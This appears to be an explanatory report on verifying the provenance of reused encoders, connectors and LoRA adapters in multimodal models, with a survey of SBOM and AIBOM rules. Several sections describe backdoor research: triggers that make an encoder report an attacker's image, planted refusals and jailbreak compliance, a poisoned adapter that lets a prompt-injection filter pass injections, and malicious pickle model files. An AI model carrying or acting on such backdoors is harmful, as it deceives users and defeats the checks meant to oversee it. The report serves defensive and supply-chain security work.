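# Provenance assurance for frozen encoders and other reused model components

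## Reused encoders, connectors and adapters, and what there is to verify about them

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Few developers train one from scratch. Most start with parts that others have trained and published, especially the network that processes images, and concentrate on joining them. Provenance assurance means establishing what each part's file is, who made it, how and from what, and whether it does anything its user would not want. Engineers can often read the source code of ordinary software they reuse, but a trained component is a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading several hundred million weights what the network will do with every picture. A developer who downloads a trained component therefore depends a good deal on what others can show about its history.

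### One image through an assembled system

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers questions about photographs, and downloads four files to build it. One is an encoder, CLIP ViT-L-336px, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Another is a language model with 7 billion weights, such as Vicuna-7B. The connector between them has about 21 million weights and comes from a third party the developer has never dealt with. The last file is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that somebody trained to improve the language model at one kind of task. Without the adapter, this is the design of LLaVA-1.5, an open model described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

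In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder takes a photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. After 24 layers of computation, it outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 squares. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works on vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), so the connector converts them. The connector is a two-layer network with a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which together have about 21 million weights. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the same figure in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* and point out that it is far below 1% of the language model's size.

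The converted vectors then take their place in the language model's input next to the words of the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole path as one expression, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$p(a \mid x, q) = L\big(a \mid [\,C(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. The encoder, connector and language model are $E$, $C$ and $L$. The function emb looks up the language model's vectors for the words of the question, and the semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

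The language model $L$ receives the photograph only as processed by the encoder $E$ and connector $C$, which may also do most of the recognition. Lee and colleagues joined the encoder of one company's model, Kimi K2.6, to another company's language model, GLM-5.2, and trained only a 50-million-weight connector between them. A linear classifier applied to the connector's output distinguished object from background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. This is only one system, but it suggests that changing the encoder or connector can change what the language model identifies in a picture, even if the language model itself stays the same.

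Most adapters today use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$ in the language model, the adapter file holds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the system computes with $W + BA$ in place of $W$ (up to a scaling factor). If the rank, which is the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$, is 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16.8 million weights needs an adapter of only about 131,000. The adapter for *OliveGemma* (2026), a food-recognition model, has 23.75 million weights, or 0.78% of the 3-billion-weight model it modifies, and takes up about 90 megabytes. Developers don't use the term "adapter" consistently. Lee and colleagues use it for their connector, which other developers call a "projector" or a "merger".

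Some connectors are built into the language model rather than stored as a separate file. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that feeds visual information into its language model through 12 additional layers, which total 2.3 billion weights. Wang and colleagues exclude such designs from their study because an attacker has no standalone connector to offer.

### Why developers reuse encoders, and who still freezes them

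The first reason developers reuse encoders is that training one takes a lot of data and computing. OpenAI trained CLIP on more than 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to Liu and Zhang's *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025). Google's newer *SigLIP 2* (2025) took 40 billion training examples and up to 2,048 of the company's AI chips. By contrast, Liu and colleagues trained everything in LLaVA-1.5 except its encoder in about 26 hours on eight graphics processors. Small developers who train their own encoder may gain very little from it. In an experiment in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), researchers gave a small model an encoder with random weights and trained the two together, which tripled the computing needed for the run. They had set a minimum of 0.10 nats (a unit of information) for the model's gain from images of printed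 text or screen layouts, and they stopped when both gains were still below 0.01.

Many developers also freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the model. Liu and Zhang give the usual reason, which is to avoid degrading an encoder that already works. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small cybersecurity model, reports that freezing also halved the memory needed for intermediate results. A frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same image, so Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 team computed the image vectors once, stored them, and trained its language models on the stored copies (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Three sizes of Gemma 3 share one frozen encoder.

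According to Lee and colleagues, developers build most current vision-language models by updating the encoder and language model together. Descriptions of the field that take LLaVA-1.5 as the template still imply that everyone keeps the encoder frozen throughout, as it did. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) outlines the common recipe, which is to train the connector with the encoder and language model frozen, then unfreeze everything. The Qwen team followed this recipe in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes unfreezing the encoder after a warm-up. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) takes both the encoder and the connector from another model, then trains all the components. Google DeepMind stayed with frozen encoders in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), as did Mistral in *Ministral 3* (2026).

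| Model | Where the encoder came from | What the developers did with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (October 2023) | CLIP | Frozen throughout | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | SigLIP, fine-tuned first | Frozen | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| SAIL-VL2 (September 2025) | Own encoder, SAIL-ViT | Frozen in the first stage, then trained | *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL (November 2025) | SigLIP 2 | Frozen in the first stage, then trained | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
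| Ministral 3 (January 2026) | Mistral Small 3.1 | Frozen, with a new connector for each model | *Ministral 3* |
| Gemma 4 (July 2026) | Google's own | Frozen, except that the 12B model has no encoder | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion (July 2026) | Ministral 3 8B | Trained | *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* |
| MOSS-VL (August 2026) | Qwen3-VL | Frozen in the first stage, then trained | *MOSS-VL Technical Report* |

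Freezing is unlikely to disappear, because the benefit of training the encoder depends heavily on the task. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.6% on average with the encoder frozen throughout and 68.4% with it trained throughout. *FineViT* (2026) found a frozen encoder good enough for general questions but not for reading charts or pointing to exact places in an image, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which presents a search model, reports large gains from training the encoder. People who adapt a finished model also tend to freeze the parts its makers trained. For *Read Before You Use* (2026), for example, researchers froze Qwen3-VL's encoder and connector and trained only a LoRA adapter on the language model.

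Freezing a reused encoder and training it further leave different evidence to check. The developer of the photograph assistant can compare the frozen CLIP file with OpenAI's release, number by number. Nobody can do that with the encoder in MOSS-VL, which began as Google's SigLIP 2 and which Qwen and then OpenMOSS changed through further training. Google fine-tuned the Gemma 3 encoder on data from visual-assistant tasks before freezing it, so its weights need not match any public SigLIP file, although *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) treats it as a "pure" SigLIP. The 12B version of Gemma 4 has no encoder to compare. A single matrix of 35 million weights replaces an encoder of 550 million, and the language model learns to do the rest of the encoder's work.

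### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives a simple case from text. A model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative and does so correctly, until someone inserts the letters "tq", whereupon it answers "negative". For images the trigger can be invisible. Liu and Zhang use a faint pattern of noise, the same for every picture, that makes the encoder treat any photograph as if it were one image of the attacker's choosing. If $f$ is the clean encoder, $f'$ the altered one, $\Delta$ the trigger and $x^*$ the attacker's image, the attacker wants two things at once:

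$$f'(x \oplus \Delta) \approx f(x^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f'(x) \approx f(x)$$

where $x \oplus \Delta$ is the picture with the trigger added. Because of the second condition, ordinary testing is little help: on any picture without the trigger, the altered encoder performs like the original.

The standard measure of the first condition is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Liu and Zhang report rates of about 99% or more for their strongest attacks, as do Wang and colleagues. A broken model that gave the attacker's answer to every input would score 100%, so researchers also report performance on clean inputs and how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger.

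Models can behave badly without having a backdoor. Liu and colleagues showed the original LLaVA a picture of a beach with a city skyline and asked what was happening in the desert, and it described a scene "set in a desert". They linked such mistakes partly to training descriptions that mention details the model cannot make out at its input resolution, and the mistakes became much rarer when they raised the resolution. Nobody planted that error, and no trigger controls it. An undesired bias, such as an encoder's association of certain jobs with men, also differs from a backdoor because it appears across ordinary inputs. Google filtered the training data for SigLIP 2 to reduce such associations. Someone could plant a bias on purpose, but a tester who knew what to measure would have a fair chance of finding it.

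Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, are harder to separate from tampering with the weights. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the weights changed, but in practice they can overlap. Liu and Zhang first compute a noise pattern against the clean encoder, which makes it an adversarial example, and then adjust the weights so that the pattern works reliably. The clearest test is to run the same image through an untampered copy of the encoder, but this requires a copy already known to be clean. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, a single faint pattern meant to work on all images was far less effective without the change to the weights.

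### Four claims about a downloaded file

When the developer of the photograph assistant asks whether a connector is safe to use, the question covers four claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

The identity claim is that these weights are, bit for bit, the ones the named producer released. A developer can check this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the producer's own hash, provided that is available from a trustworthy source. A match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the producer may be the attacker. In the scenario Wang and colleagues consider, the connector's maker trains a backdoor into it and publishes it for use with CLIP and Vicuna, so the hash of the backdoored file matches. A mismatch doesn't prove anything about behaviour either, because the bits may differ for an innocent reason such as compression. Google,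 for example, also publishes Gemma 4 encoders in compressed formats, which differ from the originals in their bits.

The origin claim is about who made the weights, and from which earlier models and data. It can be hard to establish even for a connector. Lee and colleagues took the connector that Kimi's developers had trained for Kimi's own language model and adjusted its last layer to suit the new language model. This added no weights, so the file's layout doesn't show where the connector came from. An origin claim can also be true of a component that contains a backdoor. A publisher could correctly state that it fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L-336px on a public collection of photographs, but Liu and Zhang's attack needs little more than a clean encoder and a set of ordinary images, which need not resemble the encoder's original training data. The harm comes from the loss function, the formula that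 defines the training objective.

A publisher who had to disclose the loss function would be making a process claim, namely that the weights resulted only from the declared code, data and settings. This would expose the attack just described or force the publisher to lie, but it would not expose poisoned data. Most of the earlier attacks on self-supervised encoders, as Liu and Zhang recount, alter some of the training examples and leave the algorithm and the loss function alone. For example, an attacker might post pictures containing a trigger, each with a false caption, on websites from which a laboratory later collects its data. The laboratory would then run exactly the code it declared on the data it declared, and anyone who repeated the run would get the backdoor again.

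The developer cares most about the behaviour claim, that the weights carry no hidden behaviour. None of the other three claims implies it, and most of the established tools, from bills of materials to signatures, supply evidence only for those three.

### Who might tamper

The cases above involve three kinds of tamperer, and different claims remain true for each. The original producer controls the training and can plant whatever it likes. A data poisoner corrupts the training data without accessing the producer's computers. A redistributor alters a good component and publishes the altered copy, either under the producer's name or openly as a new version.

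| Who tampers | Identity | Origin | Process | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer who hides the planting step | True | True | False | False |
| Poisoner of the producer's data | True | True | True | False |
| Redistributor posing as the producer | False | False | False | False |
| Redistributor who admits to a new version but hides the planting step | True | True | False | False |

Developers can largely protect themselves against a redistributor who poses as the producer by downloading files from the official source and comparing hashes. This is the easiest check to make, and it is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but only this kind of impostor fails it.

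The parts of the photograph assistant differ in their exposure. A well-known company produced the CLIP encoder, but the training set came from the open internet and was far too large to inspect by hand, and copies of the encoder circulate under many accounts. An attacker who alters one of these copies does not need to know who will use it. In Liu and Zhang's scenario, the attacker knows nothing about the systems built later, and any system that adopts and freezes the encoder inherits its backdoor.

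The main worry with the connector is its producer. Wang and colleagues assume that the victim is a careful developer who gets the encoder and language model from their official sources and keeps both frozen. The attacker needs only local copies of those two public files, some public data to make a small poisoned set, and a developer willing to accept a connector from a stranger. The adapter also comes from a stranger, and it acts directly on the language model. If the developer merges it, adding $BA$ permanently into $W$ to save computation, the language model's file will no longer match the hash its producer published.

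## How one tampered component changes the behaviour of the whole system

The language model in the photograph assistant has learned to treat the connector's vectors as what the picture shows, and no later step goes back to the photograph to check. Suppose someone has swapped the encoder $E$ for an altered one, $E'$, which gives a photograph carrying the trigger, $x \oplus \Delta$, exactly the vectors that the clean encoder gives the attacker's image $x^*$. Then for every question $q$ and answer $a$,

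$$L\big(a \mid [\,C(E'(x \oplus \Delta));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big) = L\big(a \mid [\,C(E(x^*));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

If the tampered encoder produces the same vectors for the triggered photograph as the original encoder produces for the attacker's image, the tampered system answers a question about the photograph as the original system would answer it about the attacker's image. The connector $C$ and language model $L$ work correctly throughout, and a better language model would only describe the wrong picture more convincingly. Real attacks make the vectors similar rather than identical, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the effect remains.

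Ordinary differences between encoders affect how the whole system performs. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which presents a new way to train encoders, describes a test in which researchers froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only a small connector between them. Accuracy then depended only on the encoder's output and the connector. Three encoders ranked in the same order with a Llama language model as with a Qwen one. If an encoder's strengths carry over from one language model to another, a planted fault probably can too.

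### An altered encoder

Liu and Zhang tested their noise-pattern attack, BadVision, by altering two encoders. They ran the altered CLIP ViT-L-336px inside LLaVA-1.5 and the altered EVA ViT-G/14 inside MiniGPT-4. One target image showed a cat lying on a carpet.

Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, measures how close triggered pictures came to the target and how little the vectors of other pictures moved. For everyday photographs from the COCO collection, the original CLIP encoder gave vectors with an average similarity of 0.29 to the target's. With the altered encoder and the trigger, this rose to 0.85. Photographs without the trigger kept a similarity of 0.95 to their old vectors. Both similarities were lower for EVA, at 0.76 for triggered photographs and 0.88 for clean ones.

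Even the looser match was enough to make LLaVA-1.5 describe the target in 100% of triggered pictures, and MiniGPT-4 in 98–99%, across five collections of images. Liu and Zhang counted a caption as a success if it mentioned the target's main concept, even if it got the details wrong. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 with the clean encoder describes a white and purple bus waiting at a stop. With the altered encoder and the trigger, it describes a painting of a smiling woman in a museum, possibly the Mona Lisa. Because the encoder supplies the false content at the start, the system can also answer follow-up questions about it consistently, which was not possible with earlier attacks that forced a fixed sentence into the output.

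On pictures without the trigger, LLaVA-1.5's scores fell by an average of only 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. With the trigger, the average relative error on the same benchmarks was 77.6%, so the system lost roughly three-quarters of its normal score. It still got nearly 35% of answers right on two question-answering benchmarks, but much of that was luck, because more than a third of the questions had only two possible answers and it got 54% of those right. On open-ended questions, it got about 15% right.

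Liu and Zhang developed the attack on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5. The same altered encoder worked in the 13-billion version without further training, again with 100% success on 2,000 photographs and no false activations on clean ones. The ImgTroj attack, which changes the connector and language model instead, had to be redone for the larger model and reached 66% success. This difference is unsurprising because the equation above holds for any $L$. But the two LLaVA models are closely related, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

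Encoder backdoors are older than these systems. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) put backdoors in CLIP and in an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, then built ordinary image classifiers on top. The classifiers inherited the backdoor even though their training was not tampered with. On three tasks (traffic signs, photographed digits and common objects), the attack's success rates ranged from 98.9% to 100%. One of the 100% scores overstates the backdoor's effect, because a digit classifier using the clean CLIP encoder already gave the attacker's answer for 54% of triggered pictures. Inheritance also depended on the picture the attacker chose to represent the target. One photograph of a truck gave a success rate of 99.7% and another gave 0.2%, because the finished classifier didn't classify the second one as a truck.

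The older attack did not work reliably on systems that generate text. When Liu and Zhang adapted it to CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, it succeeded on about 2% of triggered pictures and badly damaged performance on clean ones. With EVA, it worked about 99% of the time. A language model receives far more detailed output from the encoder than a classifier, which may use only a single vector of around 512 numbers per picture, and the attacker has to control all of that output.

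BadVision's success depends on its trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in models that process images and text, re-ran the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with a standard patch in place of the specially computed noise, and success fell to 52.7%. The result near 100% therefore applies to one combination of encoder and trigger, and an attacker could not expect it from an arbitrary pattern. The result is still serious, because an attacker can choose the best combination, and the leading detector for encoders missed it.

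### An altered connector

Wang and colleagues altered only the connector in PandaGPT, NExT-GPT and ChatBridge, three open systems that accept sound as well as images. Their encoders place pictures, sounds and text in a common vector space, so a sound can have vectors close to those of a picture. The backdoor makes the system give a fixed answer, the harmless sentence "This is a backdoor", when an input's vectors fall in a small region of that space and the input comes with the matching prompt. The attacker plants the backdoor with one type of input, but other types can also activate it. A service that accepts only audio could therefore be vulnerable to a backdoor planted with pictures.

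When the activating input was of the same type as the one used for planting, the system gave the full sentence at least 99.5% of the time. Success across types varied much more:

| System | Planted with images, activated by audio | Planted with audio, activated by images |
|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| NExT-GPT | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| ChatBridge | 61.0% | 89.0% |

Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 92.5% or more with text in PandaGPT and NExT-GPT. These attacks are less of a practical threat than they look because the researchers adjusted the text's vectors directly and did not look for words that would produce them. Nobody could type these inputs into a chat window.

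On unmodified inputs, the altered PandaGPT connectors never produced the planted sentence. The paper's introduction gives a loss of normal performance of at most 1.4%, while its detailed results for captions show changes that round to zero and a few slight gains. But the captions were poor to begin with, which left little room for a loss to show. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.07 for images and under 0.01 for audio. The weights also changed little. For the backdoor planted with images, the altered connector had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the clean one.

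This attack has no fixed trigger, so the attacker must compute a separate alteration for every picture or sound. For pictures, Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the limit in BadVision. The attack is therefore close to an adversarial example. Even with a clean connector, a similar search against PandaGPT made the model produce the planted sentence for 81.5% of pictures and 98.5% of sounds. Tampering with the connector raised those figures to 99.5% and 99.2%.

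Wang and colleagues reply that attacking a clean connector requires repeated access to the deployed system and detailed feedback from it, whereas their attack can be prepared offline. This is a fair point when some of the parts are secret, but if the encoder, connector and language model are all public, an attacker could presumably run the search on a private copy. The experiments are good evidence that a connector can store a hidden association without any visible loss of quality but, at least for sounds, weaker evidence that tampering lets an attacker do much that they couldn't do with a clean connector.

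The alteration largely survived further training. After the researchers trained the connector on clean pictures for 20 more rounds, the rate at which images activated the alteration fell from 99.5% to 81%, while the rate for audio stayed above 99%. Briefly retraining a downloaded connector on a developer's own data may therefore not remove the alteration.

### Adapters from strangers

An adapter changes the language model itself, so a backdoor in one can work without an image, and most of the recent evidence comes from text. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter for prompt injections (text written to hijack an AI system). The backdoor made the filter accept any prompt that opened with a reference to a particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards,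 so an attacker could use that reference to get an injection past it.

With 25 poisoned examples among about 570, the filter passed all 60 injections in the test set when they carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 96%, the same as that of an adapter trained on clean data. Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. On a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 15 were enough for the attack to work. The attack was less reliable on Llama 3.2 1B, where two of three adapters learned the behaviour almost fully and the third showed it only 30% of the time. An adapter with half the rank showed the behaviour about 53% of the time on the Qwen model with the same 25 examples, though it performed its intended task just as well.

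The filter had learned a broader trigger than the one in its training data. References to any RFC activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average, compared with 17% for citations of other standards in the same format. A user could therefore activate it by accident. A tester could too, but only if they happened to try RFC references.

People often combine adapters, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and this can bring a backdoor into a model along with a useful skill. In an early experiment, *LoRATK* (2024) merged an infected coding adapter with a clean mathematics one, and the planted content still appeared 55% of the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) retests the LoRATK attack. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights refused 98–99% of a set of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% afterwards, while its accuracy on its normal task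 changed by about one percentage point or less. The same test on a Llama model was uninformative, because that model refused at most 2% of the requests even before anyone tampered with it.

An attacker can backdoor an adapter that someone else has published. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents a way to do this without access to the adapter's training data, which suits an attacker who reposts the adapter as an "improved" copy. According to *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which demonstrates backdoored adapters for image generators, a single popular adapter on the sharing site Civitai can attract hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads, and such sites generally do not audit adapters for backdoors.

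### What a backdoor can make the system do

Misreading a picture is only one of the possible results. *BackdoorVLM* sorts planted behaviours into five kinds:

- Targeted refusal: the system declines to answer.
- Malicious injection: it answers normally, then adds text of the attacker's choosing, such as an advertisement.
- Jailbreak: it complies with harmful requests that it should refuse.
- Concept substitution: it replaces one concept with another in an otherwise sensible answer.
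- Perceptual hijack: it describes the attacker's image in place of the real one, as in BadVision.

The benchmark's developers trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5 on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned, using a small patch in the picture as the trigger. These are the resulting attack success rates, in per cent:

| Part trained on the poisoned data | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
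|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model only | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Language model and connector, through LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| All parts | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where a tampered encoder could make the system refuse harmless questions or comply with harmful ones, even though the language model was unaltered. This is probably because the image vectors enter the language model in the same sequence as the words of the question, so they can affect the kind of answer it gives as well as how it describes the picture. However, LLaVA-1.5 is easy to jailbreak, and the original model complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in the test even without a backdoor.

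Unlike the encoder in BadVision, the encoder in that row learned from the complete system's answers, so the attacker needed the language model too. The LoRA row is the best available evidence on adapters for multimodal systems. The planted behaviour was at least as reliable with LoRA as when the researchers trained all the weights of the same two parts, but accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 76.7 to about 74. A user would probably not suspect a backdoor from that drop, since fine-tuning without one can shift scores by as much.

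A clean, frozen encoder does not protect against tampering elsewhere. In the benchmark's main experiments, the encoder stayed frozen and only about 1% of the training examples were poisoned. Phrases in the user's question still activated every behaviour except concept substitution at least 97% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Triggers in the picture were much less reliable, especially in the newer model. A pattern blended over the whole picture caused refusals 97% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 64% in Qwen2.5-VL. It caused text injection 94% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 30% in Qwen2.5-VL. When the researchers trained the models on a phrase and a picture trigger together, the phrase alone usually accounted for nearly all of the effect.

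### Laboratory results and real incidents

All of these attacks took place in laboratories, where the researchers chose the system, the trigger and the definition of success. Most of the multimodal targets are old. LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and PandaGPT date from 2023, and the most recent system here that takes in images is Qwen2.5-VL. Large developers who now train the encoder along with everything else build rather different systems, so a 99% success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is not an estimate of the risk to their systems. It is a better guide to the risk for a small developer who still follows the LLaVA recipe with downloaded parts.

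Comparing results across papers is also risky. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026) reviews 16 papers on multimodal backdoors and finds that 14 used custom datasets. Only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker could do, and fewer than a fifth tested robustness outside their main scenario. Its case study is BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP with a reported success rate above 99%. Some later papers claimed that their defences cut this rate to near zero, while others found much less effect. When researchers used the same data and prompts for attacks and defences, most of the claimed improvement disappeared. Figures for the BadVision attack show a similar gap, with 100% in its own paper and 52.7% in *BackdoorVLM*.

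Several groups have each altered one component (an encoder, connector or adapter) and made the whole system misbehave in response to a trigger, with little or no loss of performance in ordinary use. They have not established how often an attacker would succeed against a current system whose design the attacker had to guess.

Criminals already use model-sharing sites, but the known cases involve ordinary malicious code. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file that appeared in March 2026 on Hugging Face, a leading model-sharing site. The file held a 10-kilobyte program that gave an outsider control of the victim's computer, and it contained no real weights. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) describes two files found in May 2026 that were named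 as LoRA weights. Loading them ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted an outside server. The security company Rapid7 has found model files on Hugging Face that install remote-control software, and heise online's *Hugging Face* reports a similar discovery by ReversingLabs, another security company.

Several of these attacks exploit pickle, a Python file format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. They need no trigger and work even if the model never processes an image. Developers can avoid them by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers. This does not protect against a learned backdoor, which is stored in the numbers themselves.

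There appears to be no public report of anyone deliberately planting a backdoor in an encoder that others then used in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary use would not expose such a backdoor and scanners for malicious code would not detect it.

The closest thing to a real case was an accident. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, searched Conceptual Captions, a public set of captioned web pictures, for unusual examples. They found 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with candles in the shape of a number. They suspected that models had learned these as a trigger, so they examined a ResNet-50 encoder released by OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and recovered a pattern resembling the cake. When they added this pattern to ordinary test pictures, the model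 gave the associated answer 98.92% of the time.

Nobody seems to have planted this, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the model for one that worked, and such a search can turn up an adversarial example unrelated to the training data. They think this pattern does come from the training data because it resembles the cake, which they could recognise only because the captions and pictures are public. OpenAI has not released the original CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can make the same check on the encoder in the photograph assistant.

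## What a bill of materials records and what it leaves out

Software developers also depend on components they cannot inspect in full, and many of them keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and training information. Governments have put a good deal of work into both. An AIBOM can help against a tampered encoder or connector, but mostly after someone else has discovered the tampering.

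### How an SBOM earns its value in software

An SBOM is useful because developers can compare it with a list of known security flaws. When someone finds a flaw in published software, the CVE Program normally gives it a number and a public record that names the product and the affected versions. There were about 327,000 such records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

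CVE-2026-22807 is a vulnerability in vLLM, a program for running language models. The security company Aviatrix lists versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.9 as affected. While loading a model, these versions can run an attacker's Python code without checking whether the user has allowed it.

Suppose the photograph assistant runs on vLLM 0.12.0. Its SBOM lists that name and version, along with an identifier such as a package URL, which is a standard string for looking up a package in databases. A program finds the matching database entry, and the developer installs a newer version without anyone having to examine vLLM's code again.

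In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners ask for lists complete enough that users can conclude that a new fault in an unlisted component does not affect them.

This depends on conditions that software mostly meets. Components have stable names and version numbers, so the bill of materials and the list of known faults refer to the same thing. Researchers record faults against those versions. A corrected version usually exists or soon will, so users can act on a warning.

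### What the official guidelines ask for

CISA's guidelines date from July 2026 and replace a version from 2021. Nine of their 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date. The other eight record each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. Authors who leave a field empty should state whether they do not know the answer or are withholding it. The guidelines create no new legal requirements.

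CISA intends these fields to apply to all software, including AI, but added none specifically for AI. An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", and the hash field is for an "executable component artifact". An SBOM for the photograph assistant could therefore list vLLM, leave out all four weight files, and arguably still meet the minimum.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had already tried to fill this gap in May 2026 with minimum elements for what it calls an "SBOM for AI". These come on top of the general ones and fall into seven clusters:

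| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system, its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
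| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

In the models cluster, the hash can cover the weights, so it can be used to check the identity claim directly. The producer field can name several companies, because one may train a model and another fine-tune it. CISA, by contrast, asks for a single producer for each component.

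Lineage has no field of its own. It belongs in the model description, which also covers the model's abilities and limitations and might name the model that the producer fine-tuned. The training field can be just a link to a model card, a publisher's description of a model for its users. The origin and process claims therefore rest on free text and links, which a program cannot easily match against anything. Even the field for known vulnerabilities may be just a link to the provider's own security page.

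The G7 describes its elements as "not mandatory". In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They would start from a shorter list that governments, AI companies and their customers had agreed on. That would probably produce more usable AIBOMs, although many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets and might still leave those fields empty.

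The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software, to produce an SBOM. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a reference page on the Act, the list must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. Manufacturers need not publish it, but market surveillance authorities can ask for it if they give a reason. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for this duty. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary.

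The SBOM rule does not mention weights or training data. Even if an authority counted a model file as a component, a manufacturer whose product used MOSS-VL could list MOSS-VL without adding that its encoder came from Qwen3-VL and, before that, from SigLIP 2. The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM either, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, though it does call for technical documentation on training methods and data provenance.

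### An AIBOM for the photograph assistant

A developer can find a good reference hash for one of the assistant's four files, the encoder. OpenAI puts the hash of its original encoder file in the file's download address. Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), a company's copy of that file, lists the same value. A short AIBOM might look like the following table, with invented entries for the connector and adapter.

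| Component | Field | Entry | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Hash | SHA-256 beginning 3035c92b | Yes, against OpenAI's download address |
| Encoder | Producer | OpenAI | Yes, because OpenAI's own code downloads this file |
| Encoder | Training data | More than 400 million images with text, unpublished | No, taken on trust |
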